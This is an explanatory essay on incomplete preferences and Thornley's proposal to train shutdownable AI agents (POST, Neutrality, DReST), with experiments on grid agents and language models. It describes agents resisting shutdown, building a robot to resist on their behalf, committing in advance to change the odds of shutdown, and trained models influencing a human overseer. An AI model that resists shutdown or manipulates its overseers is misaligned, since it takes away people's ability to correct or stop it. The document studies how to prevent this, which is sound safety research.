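| Gamble 1 | +$10 | −$5 | $1 | $4 |
| Gamble 2 | −$4 | +$11 | $5 | $2 |

Both gambles are better than nothing at every probability in her range, but she can't rank them. If she compares each offer only with what she holds, she accepts whichever gamble comes first and refuses the other. Someone with a single probability would end with the same gamble in either order, apart from ties. Someone who follows the lowest-value rule would also end with the same gamble, Gamble 2, because its lowest average is $2 and Gamble 1's is $1. An experimenter could therefore look for gaps in people's preferences by changing the order of the offers, provided that fear of trading didn't also make people keep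 the first gamble.

Bewley saw a difficulty with this test. After a few offers, the subject will expect more, so later gambles won't surprise her. Under his stricter version of inertia, she may then plan to move between gambles she can't rank, and the theory predicts only that each gamble she accepts is better than nothing. He thought the results would favour his theory over the lowest-value rule only if people's choices looked irregular.

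A third gamble would turn the test into a money pump. It would pay $9 if the stranger is over 40 and lose $6 otherwise, a dollar worse than Gamble 1 either way. Its average payoff is $0 if the probability that the stranger is over 40 is 0.4, and $3 if it is 0.6, so she can't rank it against Gamble 2. If she trades Gamble 1 for Gamble 2 and then Gamble 2 for the third, she is certain to end up a dollar worse off than if she had kept Gamble 1. All of Bewley's versions of inertia rule this out, whether or not she foresees the offers. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment couldn't detect such a loss, because their subjects answered each question separately and never gave up one gamble for the next.

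## Artificial agents built to leave some preferences unresolved

The designer of an artificial agent can try to build gaps into its preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes doing this so that AI systems won't resist shutdown. A system can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run, so if its makers accidentally gave it the wrong goal, it may try to stop them from switching it off. Thornley would train it to have preferences between runs of the same length but a gap between any two runs of different lengths. It would then have no reason to give anything up to cause or prevent its own shutdown. He first proposed this in a 2023 contest entry, which helped prompt Wentworth and Lorell to write *Why Not Subagents?*.

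### Why a complete ordering makes shutdown hard

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and compares a short run that yields one clip with a long run that yields three. If it has a complete ordering, it must prefer one of the runs or be indifferent. It has a reason to spend resources on preventing shutdown if it prefers the long run, and on causing shutdown if it prefers the short one. If it is indifferent, it has neither reason, but only for this pair of runs. A useful agent prefers a long run with four clips to one with three, so an agent that is indifferent between the short run and the three-clip run must prefer the four-clip run to the short one. No complete ordering can therefore be indifferent between every short run and every long run and still favour more clips within each length. This is the same pattern as A, A+ and B, with A and A+ as two short runs and B as a long one.

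*The Shutdown Problem* (2024), also by Thornley, formalises the difficulty as a theorem. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorems of this kind all assume complete preferences.

A designer could instead keep the agent's preferences complete and adjust its utilities whenever it would otherwise stop being indifferent between continuing and shutting down. Stuart Armstrong suggested adding a term to the utility function that always makes the two options exactly equal. Thornley objects that such an agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will shut it down. It has no incentive to keep its shutdown mechanism working, and it makes long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come before they pay off.

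Thornley calls his own condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X from the pair, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. The small-improvement test then distinguishes whether that lack of preference is a gap or indifference.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a different model of shutdown. A person sends a machine information about her preferences and an instruction to shut down or keep running, and the machine tries to give her what she prefers. The model requires her preferences about outcomes to be independent of her preferences about shutdown.

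### From runs to lotteries

One objection to POST is that an agent choosing at random between runs of different lengths might also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley answers that a deployed agent never chooses between runs of known length, because shutdown might come early or late whatever it does, and its actions only change the odds. A competent agent won't give any length a probability of zero, because no evidence could then raise it. So it always chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths, and POST alone doesn't determine how it chooses between them.

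Thornley has filled this gap in the theory in several ways. The 2023 entry used a principle called *Timestep Near-Dominance*, which roughly required the agent not to mind shifting probability between different shutdown times. The 2024 version used *Timestep Dominance*, which compares what two lotteries yield if shutdown comes at each possible time. Designers were to train agents to follow this principle as well as to have the gaps. The 2025 paper derives a similar condition, *Neutrality*, from POST and some assumptions about competent agents:

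1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that cover the same lengths. This follows from POST together with Negative Dominance and two further conditions.
2. If the agent has no preference between several things, it prefers not to pay to change the odds between them.
3. So if one lottery is at least as good as another for every length the run might have, and better for some length, the agent always chooses it. The odds of each length make no difference.

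Thornley illustrates the second step with an ice cream shop. A wheel determines which flavour you get, and you have no preference between the flavours. For a dollar, the server will bias the wheel towards one of them. Thornley thinks you would prefer to keep the dollar, whether or not your preferences over flavours are complete.

His main example of Neutrality is a choice about whether to resist shutdown. If the paperclip agent resists, it gives up one clip but makes a long run much more likely.

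| | Chance of a long run | Clips in a short run | Clips in a long run | Average clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of clips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more clip however long the run lasts.

This reasoning looks like the familiar mistake of ignoring how an action changes the odds. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you would rather have kept the $10, but you should pay because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that you should pay only because you prefer an intact windscreen and $10 less to a smashed windscreen. The agent does not prefer a long run with two clips to a short run with one, so this reason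 does not apply to it.

Neutrality doesn't follow from the gaps alone, however. Suppose we represent the agent with a set of utility functions. Each counts clips and adds a bonus of K to every long run, and K can be any number, positive or negative. The functions then disagree about every pair of runs of different lengths, as POST requires. But they also disagree about the two lotteries:

Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (3 + K) = 1.2 + 0.1K
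Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (2 + K) = 1.8 + 0.9K

Resisting scores higher whenever K is above −0.75. An agent with these functions has a gap between allowing shutdown and resisting it, so it may resist. Only the second step of Thornley's derivation rules this out.

That step is debatable for people. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music may see nothing wrong with paying a dollar for a better chance of law. Thornley has an additional argument for artificial agents. Suppose a coffee-fetching robot picks at random between two identical cups, and its user doesn't mind which it brings. If the robot bribes the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely, it wastes the user's money, so its trainers will discourage the bribe. It is therefore reasonable to predict that trained agents will satisfy the condition, at least when their users don't care about the difference between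 the options.

Neutral agents violate Independence, as Thornley acknowledges, and so escape Lederman's conflict between it and Negative Dominance.

### What the agent will pay for

Neutrality doesn't settle choices where one option is better for short runs and the other for long ones. Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, for these cases. The agent has a utility function for each run length. To evaluate an option, it calculates the expected utility given each length and adds up the results, ignoring how likely the option makes each length.

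To add them up, the agent needs a common scale. Its designers can set one by training it to be indifferent between suitable pairs of lotteries. The agent can then compare an extra dollar in a short run with an extra dollar in a long run, even though it has no preference between the runs themselves. A bonus of K for long runs would add K to both totals and leave their ranking unchanged.

Suppose an extra dollar counts equally in both lengths, and consider two more of Thornley's examples:

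| | Chance of a long run | Earned in a short run | Earned in a long run | Sum | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take $1 now | 0.99 | $1 | $1 | 2 | $1.00 |
| Invest | 0.99 | $0 | $3 | 3 | $2.97 |
| Work | 0.99 | $1 | $101 | 102 | $100 |
| Steal | 0.01 | $2 | $102 | 104 | $3 |

The agent gives up a dollar now for three dollars later, so it can still make long-term investments. It will also give something up to avoid accidents. A robot that crosses a busy road might be hit by a car, but an accident isn't a shutdown signal, so a run in which the robot is hit can be the same length as one in which it isn't. The robot therefore waits for the traffic to pass.

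But the agent won't give up even one dollar to avoid shutdown. Stealing earns it a dollar more at either length, so it steals, even though this makes shutdown almost certain and costs its user $97 on average. Thornley admits that such agents will be reckless, but replies that because the agent won't resist, people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a fair answer if the harm is reversible, but it is less reassuring if the agent's first reckless act does serious damage.

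The argument for shutdown also assumes that resisting makes the agent worse off at some run length and no better off at any. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resisting uses resources the agent could have spent on its goals. But suppose the paperclip agent treats success in resisting as evidence of its own power, and so would expect ten clips in a long run instead of two. Resisting now has a sum of 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown 1 + 3 = 4, so on this scale Neutrality+ favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little into resisting and probably fail. He also expects agents to be less sure about whether people will let them continue than about their own power, so surviving without resisting would be better news.

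### Rewarding an agent for variety

Thornley and several colleagues train agents with a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same game many times in a row and earns less for repeating a length that it has already chosen often. In the i-th game of a series, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1
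- a is the number of earlier games in the series in which the agent chose the same length
- k is the number of lengths available
- m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose

The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length if it had divided its earlier games equally among them. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run in its first two games. In the third game, choosing the short run again multiplies its reward by 0.9, and choosing the long run multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Long runs offer more coins, and dividing by m removes the advantage this would give them.

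The agent can't see or remember the lengths it chose before. If it could, it might alternate between them. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), by Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues, proves that without this information, every policy that maximises expected reward gives each length the same probability and then collects as much as that length allows. In their experiments, they trained simple agents, which stored what they learned in a table, to find their way around a single grid.

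Cullen and colleagues moved to neural networks and tested them on unfamiliar grids. Each grid contained walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They used 976 grids for training and 200 for testing, and no test grid was a rotated or reflected version of a training grid. They compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins under two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the episode length it has chosen. *Neutrality* measures how randomly it chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

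| | Usefulness | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the agents as near-optimal in grid worlds. That is generous for the unfamiliar grids, where their neutrality score was about 0.75. An agent that chose one length 79 per cent of the time and the other 21 per cent would score about the same. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that DReST improved usefulness, and they suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

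They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. In another test, models could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The model trained with DReST did this 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for one trained with the ordinary reward. But a model that had only learned to pick at random between two options would also do this about half the time.

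### Paying for a better chance of a long run

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses a better test and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training prompts describe tasks such as writing a policy memo. The model can keep the default shutdown time or ask for more time, and either way it can do the job better or worse. After training, both models kept the default about half the time and asked for more time about half the time. In both cases, they almost always chose the better result available.

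The researchers then gave the models lotteries, which had not appeared in training. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend time changing the odds of shutdown.

| | Chance of a long run | Score in a short run | Score in a long run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 0.4 | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 0.7 | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

In all 500 prompts, changing the odds raised the average but lowered the score at each length. A neutral agent should never do it.

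| | Average probability of changing the odds | Prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after training | 0.23 | 0% |

Learning to answer at random can't explain these results, because it would have moved the probabilities towards 0.5, and both models ended well below that. The training prompts contained no lotteries, so the results support Thornley's prediction that agents trained on POST will tend towards Neutrality.

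The control prompts give a clearer idea of what each model learned. In some of them, changing the odds also improved the score at each length, so a neutral agent should change them. Qwen favoured doing so in these prompts, was close to indifferent when changing the odds was free, and was weakly against it when it lowered both the average and the score at each length. Llama was reluctant to change the odds even when doing so would have improved its score at each length. It may therefore have learned to avoid tampering with shutdown rather than to ignore the odds. Avoiding tampering could be just as useful for safety, but it is weaker evidence that training created the gaps Thornley wants.

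A probability of 0.30 also adds up over repeated choices. If a system had ten independent chances to give something up for a longer run, and took each with that probability, it would take at least one about 97 per cent of the time. A system that always gave its most likely answer would do much better, because changing the odds was almost never the most likely answer.

### Would the agent gain by completing its preferences?

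If Wentworth and Lorell are right, agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences, which would undermine Thornley's proposal. If A and A+ are short runs and B is a long one, a contract that allows swaps from A to B and from B to A+ gives the agent reasons to interfere with its own shutdown. Choosing a completion at random wouldn't help, because every completion either ranks some long run against some short one or makes them exactly tied.

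Thornley replied to *Why Not Subagents?* that a far-sighted agent can avoid dominated plans without a contract. He accepts that such an agent may come to act as if it had filled some of the gaps in its preferences. He doesn't think this threatens the proposal, because his condition on lotteries still stops the agent from accepting a loss to change when shutdown comes.

Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over lotteries that cover the same run lengths. If Thornley is right that the agent will only choose between such lotteries once it is in use, none of its choices will involve a gap in its preferences, so trade will have no gaps to complete. Its designers create the gaps during training by offering it runs of known length, and the gaps later show only in its disregard for the odds of shutdown. But the agent's complete ordering isn't an expected-utility ranking, since it violates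 Independence.

If the neutral agent turned into an ordinary maximiser of average clips, it would resist shutdown rather than allow it, and would end up with one clip fewer at either length. The neutral agent sees this only as a loss, so it wouldn't choose to make the change. The change can be worthwhile by the agent's own standards if it commits itself before it learns something important.

Thornley gives an example, adapted from earlier work by Soares and colleagues. An agent earns $2 in its first two steps, and a coin toss decides its prospects for the third:

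- After bad news, it will certainly run for the third step but earn nothing in it.
- After good news, it has an 80 per cent chance of shutdown before the third step, and earns $3 in that step if it survives.

Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good, cutting the chance of early shutdown from 80 to 20 per cent. Short runs earn $2 with or without the robot. Long runs earn, on average,

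without the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50
with the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = $3.33

The robot raises the average because more of the long runs now follow good news. If building it is free, the agent builds it. If building it costs the same in short and long runs, and a dollar counts equally in both, Neutrality+ still favours the robot at any price below about 42 cents. Yet after good news, the agent wouldn't pay anything to resist shutdown itself.

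Some commitments of this kind are improvements under every function in the earlier example's set, however large its bonus for long runs. Suppose the agent hears either good or bad news, with equal probability, and then has a 50 per cent chance of a second step. That step earns $10 after good news and nothing after bad. For $1, the agent can raise the chance to 90 per cent after good news, or lower it to 10 per cent after bad. Once it has heard the news, it refuses to pay in either case. If it had committed to paying in both cases, long runs would be just as likely as before, and its average earnings would rise from $2.50 to $3.50. The pizza contract has the same structure, since it replaced A with A+ and left B as frequent as before. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to a neutral agent that expects news, even though the agent foresees all its options.

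Thornley accepts that his agents have an incentive to make some commitments of this kind, and that money pumps that exploit violations of Independence might lead them to change their preferences. He expects this to cause little trouble in practice. An agent can gain only if it can bind its future self or another system under its control, and doing so uses resources. Neutral agents would also choose the method that uses the fewest resources, and people would probably notice it.

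The point about resources is weaker here than it was for ordinary resistance. Any loss is enough to stop a neutral agent from resisting shutdown directly in cases like the paperclip example, but the loss must exceed the gain to stop it from committing itself in advance. Shutdown as Wentworth describes it in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* presumably includes shutting down the system's tools and offspring, so a robot built to resist would also defeat its purpose.

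Thornley adds that an agent that does change its preferences can do little better than shut itself down immediately unless it gets the very best news. Bad prospects would then no longer lower the average for long runs. He calls this benign, and it would be fairly safe, but people would have little use for an agent that switched itself off most of the time.

### What training might do to the gaps

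Training can also change an agent's preferences without the agent wanting it to. Thornley's reply to the contract argument left open the case of a far-sighted designer who shapes a short-sighted agent, and a training process can have the same effect as such a designer. If the reward depends on average earnings over many runs with good and bad news, training favours the commitments that a neutral agent would refuse after hearing the news.

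Training on ordinary rewards works against preference gaps even without new information. The grid agents trained on coins alone always had a neutrality score of zero, and Qwen chose the long run 99.5 per cent of the time before DReST training. These systems took the longer run when it offered more of what they had learned to pursue, although nobody had exploited them or offered them trades.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that companies use DReST in the training tasks they would use anyway, and give agents clear ways to affect how long they run. This would reduce the conflict between the two kinds of reward. But the experiments stop when DReST training stops, so we don't know whether the models' neutrality would survive later training with an ordinary reward.

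The experiments also provide little evidence about trade. Each prompt asks for one decision, and the model never holds an option it could swap for another, so the results don't show whether it would remember what it had turned down or follow a plan. It also can't sign a contract or change its own training. In the main lottery test, the model could give something up only to make a long run more likely, but Wentworth's test for a gap also requires that the agent never give something up to move in the other direction.

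A direct test of the contract argument would need at least two decisions. In one trial, the experimenter could tell a model that good or bad news is coming and offer to let it commit, for a price, to changing the odds of shutdown. In a separate trial, the experimenter would give it the news first and then offer the same change at the same price. A model that follows Neutrality+ should accept the first offer if the price is low enough, and refuse the second at any price.
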